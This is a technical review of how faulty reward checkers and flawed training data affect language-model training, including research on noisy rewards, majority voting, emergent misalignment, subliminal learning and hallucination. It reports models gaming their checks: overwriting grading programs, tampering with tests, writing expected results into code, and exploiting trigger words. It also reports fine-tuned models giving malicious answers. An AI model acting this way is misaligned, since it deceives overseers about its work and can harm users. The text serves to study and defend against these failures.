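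average advantage of correct responses − average advantage of wrong responses = J / σ

The formula assumes large groups. From it, Rad and colleagues derive how the share of wrong responses, p, changes during training. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct response and one kind of wrong response, it is

change in p per step = −learning rate × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. When J is positive, wrong responses become rarer. When it is zero, their share does not change on average, and when it is negative, they come to dominate. The last two factors make learning fastest at intermediate difficulty and stop it when the policy never answers correctly, because training cannot reinforce an answer that the policy never writes.

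Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect how fast the policy learns but not the eventual outcome. With J at 0.5, for example, the policy would need about twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, treating the unit test results as the truth and flipping some of them at random. The table shows accuracy on 594 other problems after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

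| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Accuracy follows J closely, and a J only slightly below zero destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems. But of the two checkers with a J of 0.3, the one with false negatives led to accuracy 1.4 points higher than the one with false positives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formula for late training, although the formula predicts the opposite, faster progress without false negatives. The standard deviation of the rewards is a more likely explanation. On a question that the policy gets right 13% of the time, the checker with false positives accepts 74% of responses, while the one with false negatives accepts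 4%. Their rewards have standard deviations of 0.44 and 0.19, so J / σ is 0.68 for the first and 1.55 for the second. In groups of eight, the size used in the experiment, the difference in J / σ shrinks to about 25%. Chance may also have contributed, because the gap in accuracy is small.

The runs ended while accuracy was still well below the clean result, so the experiment does not show that noisy training eventually catches up. Catching up also requires training without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With one, the policy settles where the penalty balances the rewards. A smaller J weakens the rewards, so the policy settles at a lower accuracy no matter how long training lasts.

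### How much random error models tolerate

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) selected a share of the questions and reversed the verdict on every response to them. They used PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a separate network's prediction instead of a group average. With 40% of questions flipped (J = 0.2), Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 5% on MATH-500 to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% with no flips. With 50% flipped (J = 0), training failed.

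Wrong rewards did more harm in some other experiments. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with only 30% of questions flipped, although a J of 0.4 should at worst slow learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a fixed number of passes through the data and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but not clipping, which limits how much a response can influence one update. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

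It also matters whether errors affect whole groups or single responses. Gupta and Joshi report that *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (Plesner and colleagues, 2026) found errors in single responses more harmful on programming tasks. Lv and colleagues expected such errors to do little harm. Flipping every verdict in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of clean training, whereas flipping the verdicts on 10% of single responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. GRPO's formula suggests a reason. If all eight responses in a group are correct, reversing every verdict leaves their rewards equal, so the policy learns nothing from the group, but reversing one verdict gives a correct response an advantage of −2.65.

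### Random flips and a model's own mistakes

In *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced correct answers in the key with wrong answers that the model itself had given. This may explain why their conclusion seems to contradict that of Plesner and colleagues. According to Gupta and Joshi, the replacements lowered the average score on five maths benchmarks by 1.5 points at a noise rate of 10% and by 9.8 points at 100%. The trained models were also less likely than the untrained one to solve a problem at least once in several attempts.

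Suppose a question asks how many posts a fence has, and a policy answers correctly 40% of the time, counts the gaps instead 20% of the time, and gives scattered wrong answers otherwise. If the answer key contains an arbitrary wrong number, no response matches it, so every reward is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. If the key contains the number of gaps, the checker rewards counting gaps. The same misunderstanding can put wrong answers in the key for many other questions, and training then pushes the policy toward the same mistake each time. Randomly flipped verdicts push it in different directions on different questions, so correct verdicts can outweigh them.

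The two results are closer than the titles suggest. Flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by no more than about 2 points, and replacing 10% of the labels with the model's own mistakes lowered them by 1.5, although the studies used different tasks and measures. Even when every label was wrong, the model did not collapse, perhaps because a wrong answer often contains mostly sound reasoning in the right format. Arbitrary wrong answers can do more harm when they make up the whole answer key. Egashira and colleagues note that performance collapsed completely when Zhu and Kang randomized the answers.

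### Planted errors in arithmetic tasks

Egashira and colleagues added both random and systematic errors to an otherwise exact checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, using a variant of GRPO with four responses per question. Training lasted 500 steps and always used new questions. The table shows each model's accuracy on 500 further questions.

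| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accept 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Reject 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Reject correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Reject correct answers that do not use that marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accept wrong answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
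| Accept any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accept any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In a delay, accuracy lags behind clean training but reaches a similar level. In a plateau, accuracy stops improving too early, and in a collapse it falls.

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still 13.5 points below the clean result after training with half of its correct answers rejected. Systematic false negatives did little harm because the policy could learn to avoid whatever triggered them. In an extreme test where the checker rejected every response in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated words that made the language-identification program misclassify its responses. But a policy cannot avoid every false negative. If a checker rejects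 all answers in one subject, the policy receives no useful signal there.

When the checker accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer within about 50 steps. The responses in each group then all had the same reward, so learning stalled.

The two trigger words had different effects because the policy answered differently with each. With "Certainly", it began its response with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", it wrote Python code and made up the code's output, so the reward reinforced a way of responding that almost always gave a wrong answer.

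These patterns held across three repetitions with different random seeds, and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo showed the same three outcomes.

### What determines whether a false positive does harm

Egashira and colleagues predict a trigger's effect from its conditional advantage, which they define as the average advantage, calculated from the true rewards, of the responses that contain the trigger. A positive value means that those responses tend to be better than others to the same question. The researchers then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time rewarding a different three-token phrase that appeared in 5% to 15% of responses before training. The table shows four examples.

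| Rewarded phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to spread along with correct answers and cause a plateau. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear before the policy learned to exploit them. With "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating the instructions in its prompt and never answered the question.

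A trigger also has to earn rewards reliably. When "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but accuracy did not collapse completely. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the word, and training was almost as good as with a perfect checker. A correct answer always earns a reward, so once the policy is right more than half the time, it earns more by trying to answer correctly than by using this trigger.

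J measured before training cannot predict these outcomes. Suppose 5% of wrong responses contain "python" before training. A checker that accepts those responses has a false positive rate of 5% and a J of 0.95. A checker that accepts half of all wrong answers at random has a J of only 0.5, yet Qwen trained with it reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 0.6% for the "python" trigger. J averages over all wrong responses, so a rare trigger barely affects it at first. Once training has spread the trigger to nearly every response, J falls to about zero.

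The outcome also depends on the model being trained. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, so the same checker did it no harm. Reducing false positives can even make the outcome worse. When the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the correct value, the initial false positive rate fell, but final accuracy was lower than when they accepted both sides, especially for OLMo. This is probably because the checker now rewarded consistent overestimates or underestimates.

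### Exploits and leaks in real checkers

Policies can also exploit reward flaws that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with a judge model that tended to accept answers beginning with stock reasoning phrases. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the phrase "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed. In most of those five, the policy settled on empty responses within about 170 steps.

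Some policies can alter the checker, for example by overwriting the program that grades them. In one experiment, Phi-4-mini's early attempts to do this failed, and it tried less often for a while before finding a method that worked. By the end, it was cheating in 99.9% of its answers and solving 1.2% of the programming problems. This pattern was most likely when the policy had little chance of earning rewards without cheating.

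But a systematic false positive is not always exploitable. In a 2026 study of MBPP's short programming exercises, which Gupta and Joshi also cite, tests that accepted some wrong programs inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on other problems changed by only 0.20 points. The share of false positives did not grow over 800 steps. Wrong programs that pass the tests for different exercises probably have little in common, so the policy has no general exploit to learn. A developer who judged progress by the training reward would still have greatly overestimated it.

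### Majority-vote rewards

A developer without an answer key can use the policy to create one. The policy answers each question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and responses that match it earn a reward. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 37% of these labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Most wrong answers differed from one another, so they rarely matched a wrong label and correctly earned no reward.

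For example, when the label is wrong, 10% of responses might match it, 3% might give the correct answer, and the remaining 87% might give other wrong answers. The first two groups get the wrong reward and the other 87% rightly get zero. If the label is correct for 37% of questions, every reward on those questions is right. The overall share of correct rewards is then

0.37 × 100% + 0.63 × 87% = 92%

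The 92% is less impressive than it looks because it consists largely of zeros for wrong answers, which a checker that rejected everything would also get right. When the label is wrong, only wrong responses earn a reward, and in the example J on those questions is about −0.1.

Majority voting can still help for a while. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a small set of competition problems, from 12.9 to 40.2. In longer runs on large training sets, the method tends to collapse because training makes the policy's responses agree with one another more often. If the share of responses that match a wrong label grows from 10% to 80%, the share of wrong rewards on that question also grows, even though the label stays the same. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps while the reward kept rising.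 In another, the accuracy of the policy's responses fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

A policy can lose the ability to solve some problems before its average accuracy falls. Across three models in one study, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% became newly solvable, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose. The models had presumably become more consistent on the problems they could still solve.

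### The dispute over spurious rewards

Gupta and Joshi report a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information, so J is zero and they should teach a policy nothing. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's improvement largely disappeared on AIME 2025. Researchers have offered three explanations.

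One possible explanation for why random rewards improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B is that clipping favours responses the model is already likely to give. With random rewards, the pushes towards and away from each response cancel on average, but clipping can block some of them unevenly. The model often solves problems by writing code, and training would have strengthened this useful habit. However, Rad and colleagues' analysis suggests that the effect should be small, because clipping does not change the main direction of learning when each update is small.

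Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during pretraining and the later training only prompted it to recall the answers. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems from memory, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this explanation on newly generated arithmetic problems, where Qwen improved steadily only with correct rewards. Random rewards gave at most small and unstable improvements, and inverted rewards quickly ruined performance, as the formula with J would predict.

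The remaining explanation is that a model can improve with almost any reward on tasks it already does well. Supporters of this explanation argue that clipping has too weak an effect to explain the results, and that models other than Qwen also improve. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of logic task. Llama rarely used code on those tasks, so a habit of writing code probably doesn't explain the improvement there.

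Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using any of 40 phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking its answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, almost as high as when the rewards were flipped for 40% of the questions. It then declined, because the model kept reconsidering its answers until it ran out of space. Most of the improvement must have come from abilities that the model already had.

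Contamination explains the MATH-500 result well but doesn't explain Llama's gains on the logic tasks, so more than one explanation may be right. The studies also differ in prompts, clipping and models. Their results make experiments on noisy rewards harder to interpret, since a model that improves under random rewards will also seem to tolerate a bad checker. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

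### Correcting the rewards

If a developer knows a checker's error rates, the training procedure can compensate for them. Backward correction converts each reward with the same formula that CleanRM uses for labels:

corrected reward = (reward − false positive rate) / J

With a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 10%, the correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.14 and a reward of 0 to −0.29. Correcting the rewards before GRPO calculates the advantages would have no effect, because subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages for 1.14 and −0.29 as for 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected rewards in place of the advantages. Like other corrections that divide by J, this one becomes unstable when J is small.

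Forward correction needs only the false negative rate, which Cai and colleagues estimate during training. Each accepted response gets a weight equal to that rate, and each rejected response gets the rate minus 1. In the example, these weights are +0.1 and −0.9. The checker accepts 90% of correct responses, so their average weight is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Wrong responses have an average weight of

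0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7

which is −J. Training leaves correct responses alone on average and makes wrong ones less likely, so the correct ones take up a larger share.

Gupta and Joshi report that forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 in a test where the checker rejected correct answers because of their format. When the errors came from a real matching rule, the improvement was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Another group's corrections raised maths scores by up to 6.7 points when reward models scored the answers and the developers had estimated those models' error rates on a labelled sample.

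Both corrections assume that errors depend only on whether a response is correct. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this is often false in practice, and that the formulas then correct only an average error. When Zhu and Kang used the model's own mistakes as labels, forward correction failed even when given the true error rates, and rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked. No study in the survey tested either correction against a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger.

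### Better checkers

A more accurate checker can prevent wrong rewards, but training often improves only modestly. The table lists improvements that Gupta and Joshi report, all in tests where the main problem was a matching rule that rejected correct answers.

| Change to the checker | Improvement | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| Small judge reviews answers the rule rejects (TinyV) | 2.6 to 2.8 points | 6% per step |
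| Rule followed by a judge model | 2.3 points | 25.7% |
| Trained judge (xVerify) instead of the Math-Verify rule | 0.8 points | Not given |

xVerify classifies answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, yet using it for training made little difference. One reason may be that random and avoidable false negatives mostly slow learning, so removing them saves time more than it raises the final score. Gupta and Joshi also note that studies rarely report the false positives that a judge adds.

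Large differences in judge accuracy matter. In one study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Plesner and colleagues' best reward on programming tasks rose from 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

Developers can also train a judge to resist known exploits. One team searched for short strings that its judge wrongly accepted and retrained the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the eight runs that had collapsed before no longer did. But when the team searched again, it found new strings that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. A policy trained for longer might learn to produce them too.

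### Occasional trusted checks

Even when an exact checker is impractical to use throughout training, a developer may be able to use it occasionally. Egashira and colleagues tested this by switching between their faulty checker and a perfect one. Using the perfect checker at every tenth step turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse caused by "python" required using it at every second step.

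The policy usually kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Once every response contains the trigger, the faulty checker gives them all the same reward, so the policy learns only from the true rewards. Even if the harm disappears, a developer cannot conclude that the exploit has gone, and the policy could become worse again if the perfect checks stopped.

Trusted checks can also stabilize majority voting. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that rewards the majority answer only if the Lean proof assistant accepts a formal proof of it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on the true answers. In another study, adding correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random. A random selection includes some problems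 on which the majority is already right, where a correct label changes nothing.

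## Effects of wrong data outside the task it was made for

A label-accuracy audit uses a trusted sample to estimate the share of training labels that are wrong. This share is a good guide to the harm only if wrong labels mostly affect the task they were made for. In several experiments, including some where every label was correct, training data also changed how a model answered unrelated questions.

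### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as saying it was willing to harm people. The team called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the size of the effect depended on the questions. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the original team had picked afterwards as interesting, but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

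Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause the misalignment. In another control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the prompts so that the user requested insecure code for a computer security class. This prevented the misalignment. An audit of the code would find the same flaws in both datasets, so the error rate alone cannot explain the difference.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to wrong advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Models trained on either kind of wrong answer gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, while models trained on the correct answers did not. For example, a model trained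 on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

The researchers propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including malicious ones. Imitating a malicious character makes bad car advice more likely, so fine-tuning on such advice strengthens that character and its other habits. They found a feature of GPT-4o's internal activity that responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original model malicious, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models less so. This is good evidence that the feature contributes to these broad effects, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes their cause as contested.

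### How much wrong data it takes

Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of correct and wrong answers. For health advice, 25% wrong answers were enough to cause misalignment, while for code it took 75% insecure code. The feature for dubious characters became more active with as little as 5% wrong data, even though the models gave no malicious answers in the tests at that level.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports a sharp drop in safety and performance when only 10% of the data is incorrect. But it compares the fine-tuned models with the original GPT-4o, and fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model somewhat less safe, so the incorrect data may not explain the whole drop in safety. Mixing in ordinary conversations seems to reduce the effect. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), six small models were trained on half harmful advice and half general chat, and only one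 became significantly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time.

In these experiments, a model wrote the wrong answers on purpose. Honest mistakes may be less dangerous, because they don't suggest a malicious author. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on data written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

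### Replications of emergent misalignment

Schreiber and Goldstein trained separate versions of GPT-4o and 12 open models on secure and insecure code, then had each version complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A judge model scored the completions, and a second judge agreed with it only moderately (κ = 0.65). Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned only if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the version trained on secure code. GPT-4o met this criterion, but only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, met it in each of two runs.

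Bad advice has a stronger effect than insecure code. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned on the same test. However, some of the test's questions are about safety and harm, which is close to the subject of the training data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

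The misalignment from insecure code usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs where it occurred, the model had learned at least 90% of the task before the misalignment appeared, so stopping early avoided it. But the task was writing insecure code, so a developer who had not noticed the flaws in the data would still get a model that wrote insecure code. With medical advice, stopping early never avoided the misalignment while keeping that level of task performance.

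The effect may also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues reduced the misaligned answers to 0.1% with 35 short training steps on secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found a similarly fast recovery, but traced most of it to differences in the length of the training responses. When the lengths were evened out, the models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover. Differences in length might also explain the recovery in Wang and colleagues' experiment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which three remedies left some misaligned behaviour that particular prompts could still bring out.

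A label audit could detect the wrong answers in all these datasets if the auditors knew what to look for. Insecure code can pass every unit test, and subtly wrong health advice may take a physician to spot. But the auditors could not predict the effect of training on those answers from the error rate, since the same rate can be harmless or harmful depending on the subject, the model and the stated purpose of the request.

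### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through data that does not mention it, which they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describe the procedure:

1. Give a teacher model a trait, for example with an instruction that it loves cats.
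2. Have it respond to unrelated prompts, such as requests to continue a list of numbers.
3. Remove any response that refers to the trait.
4. Fine-tune a student model on the remaining responses, then ask it questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The student names cats more often than before, even though it was trained only on numbers. Other traits, including misalignment, can spread in the same way.

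Cloud and colleagues explained this with an argument about models that start from the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a tiny model has three weights, a, b and c, all starting at zero. Its preference for cats equals a, and the number it prints equals a + b. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises a to 1, so the teacher now prints 1 instead of 0. A student with the same starting weights then learns to print 1 too. Gradient descent, the usual training method, divides the change equally between the two weights that affect the number, so a and b both rise to 0.5, and the student acquires half of the teacher's preference for cats.

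If the student's printed number depended on b and c instead, the same training would leave a at zero. In a real network, the starting weights help determine which weights affect which outputs, so a student that starts with different weights may learn the numbers without learning the preference.

More generally, let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let g be the gradient, which measures how much each weight affects a given output. If the change is small, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about g · Δ, the sum of each weight's change times its effect. One step of training towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

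step = learning rate × (g · Δ) × g

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

step · Δ = learning rate × (g · Δ)²

A square is never negative, so the student cannot move away from the teacher's change, whatever the output is about. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof covers only the first step near the shared starting point and does not guarantee that later steps go in the same direction.

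*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes an experiment in which the training data has little in common with what the student learns. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits but also has extra outputs that play no part in the classification. The student has the same starting weights and learns only to copy the extra outputs on images of random noise. It still acquires some of the teacher's ability to recognize digits, without having seen a digit or a label.

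### Transfer between different models

Early experiments suggested that subliminal learning requires shared starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, which exist in versions that differ in only one or two respects. Under many training settings, they trained teacher models to favour an animal, then trained student models on numbers the teachers generated. They trained control students on numbers from a model with no added preference.

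The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median increase among those students alone.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
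| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same starting weights, different pretraining text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: different starting weights, same pretraining text | 48% | 3.4 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer can therefore occur without shared starting weights, but it is much weaker and less common than between copies of the same model. In OLMo, sharing the pretraining text mattered at least as much as sharing the starting weights. The gradient argument explains why the effect is strong between identical models but does not cover transfer between different models. All these models are far smaller than commercial ones, so the figures may not apply to those.

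To find where the signal is, Tang and colleagues also replaced every number in a set of ordinary sequences with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher produced each number. These sequences still transferred 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo. Much of the signal can therefore lie in the frequencies of the numbers across the whole dataset. A filter that checks one response at a time can't remove this part of the signal, because no single number reveals a preference for cats.

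A label audit would miss subliminal learning because any list of numbers that follows the instructions is a correct response, so the dataset could be 100% accurate. Comparing the dataset's number frequencies with those in an unmodified model's output might reveal that something had changed, but not what. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies the trait from the change in the student's weights, and cites a method that recovers it from the training data by searching for a prompt that would explain the data. A developer can also reduce the risk by testing the teacher for unwanted traits, but only those that someone thinks to test for.

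### Reward hacking inherited from a teacher

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit a faulty checker, called reward hacking, and a few bad examples in earlier supervised training can make this more likely. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this with a version of the Countdown number puzzle in which the model writes its answer into a program that comes with its own test. The model can solve the puzzle or tamper with the files so that the test passes anyway. The researchers can easily measure the amount of hacking by checking every answer against the original puzzle.

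The dataset consists of the 15,599 solutions that passed the test, out of about 16,000 collected from OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these solutions were hacks, because o4-mini sometimes cheated without being asked to when it could not find a solution.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, and two of them learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the other six on o4-mini's solutions before giving them the same reinforcement learning. By Gupta and Joshi's count, two of these six then learned to hack, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Both models hacked at rates near zero after fine-tuning, but their rates peaked at 80% to 90% during reinforcement learning. Two others hacked less than 20% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all.

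The clearest evidence that the hacks were responsible is that hacking stayed near zero when the researchers deleted every hack from the data and trained Qwen2.5-7B again in the same way. The model also solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried.

A higher share of hacks had a larger or faster effect. With 2,000 examples in total, three smaller models started hacking later when 5% of the examples were hacks than when 10% or 20% were. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% at all three shares. The two Qwen models levelled off at about 19% and 40% with 5% hacks, and at 45% to 52% with 10% or 20%.

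The hacking also spread to other programming tasks. On HumanEval's short exercises, a judge model classified 3% of Qwen2.5-7B's passing programs as hacks before any of this training and 38% afterwards. The models used a different method there, writing the expected test results directly into the program. The judge's classifications agreed reasonably well with people's (κ between 0.60 and 0.81).

In a later experiment with the same puzzle, *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used example solutions, 10% of which were hacks. A model trained only to pass the test quickly learned to exploit it. Adding a reward for resembling the examples nearly eliminated the hacking, probably because 90% of them were genuine solutions. This reward would help less if most of the examples were hacks.

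An audit would have detected these hacks by checking the solutions against the original puzzles, but not by rerunning the tests. It would also have needed a large sample. At a rate of 1.2%, there is a 30% chance that 100 randomly chosen solutions include no hacks (0.988¹⁰⁰), and it takes about 250 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. After finding a hack, the developer would still have had to decide to act, even though 98.8% of the dataset was correct, a much higher share than in most human-labelled data.

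### Correct facts that teach a model to guess

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a model. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether correct training data can cause hallucinations if the facts are new to the model. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, questions such as where a place is. They asked each question 170 times and classified the fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

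The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. With early stopping, the unknown facts did little harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 passes through a dataset of only unknown facts, overall test accuracy had fallen from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8%. On facts that the original model reliably knew, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

Gekhman and colleagues think the model learned to give answers that its existing knowledge did not support, and then did the same on other questions. The damage extended to kinds of questions that were absent from the fine-tuning data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes later work which found that newly learned answers also become more probable in irrelevant contexts. Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on short factual questions, so the effect may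 be larger or smaller in current models or longer answers.

They also replaced the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". The table shows the results for a dataset in which half the facts were unknown, with training stopped at the best point. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Training answer for unknown facts | Questions answered | Accuracy on those | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
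|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct fact | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| "I don't know" | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% |

A label audit would find no errors in the original dataset, because every answer was correct. Detecting the problem requires comparing the labels with what the model has already learned, so a dataset that suits one model can harm another.

### Grading that penalizes "I don't know"

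The second model in the table above gives far fewer wrong answers, but an ordinary test would rank it lower because it gets fewer questions right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucinations persist largely because tests are graded this way. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, MATH and SWE-bench among the tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

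Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. A guess that has a probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − c × (1 − p)

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 | 0 |
| 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.6 | 0 |

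If wrong answers carry no penalty, even a wild guess scores better on average than "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right, p, is greater than c / (1 + c), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. A penalty of 1 would also reverse the ranking of Gekhman and colleagues' two models, giving the first −14 points per 100 questions and the second about +14.

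The same incentive exists in reinforcement learning, even with a perfect checker (J = 1). Suppose a policy gives eight responses to a question it cannot answer: one lucky guess, five wrong guesses and two responses of "I don't know". If only the correct answer earns a reward, GRPO gives the lucky guess an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other responses −0.38. The six guesses average +0.13, so training makes guessing more likely and "I don't know" less likely.

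Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to pretraining, where they can arise even if all the text is true. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from others. The share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many more are missing from it. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has only been pretrained to answer at least 20% of questions about birthdays incorrectly. The result does not apply to a model that always answers "I don't know", but such a model would be poor at predicting text.

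They use an argument about incentives to explain why later training fails to remove hallucinations, but they do not establish how much of the problem comes from grading. They also cite evidence that preference training can reduce hallucinations, so later training does not always encourage guessing. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers expressed no doubt. Training that rewards guessing would be expected to produce this result, but human raters' preference for assertive answers could also produce it.

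To find this problem, a developer has to check whether the scoring rule ever gives a wrong answer a lower score than "I don't know". Checking the answer key would not reveal it, because the key can be entirely correct.
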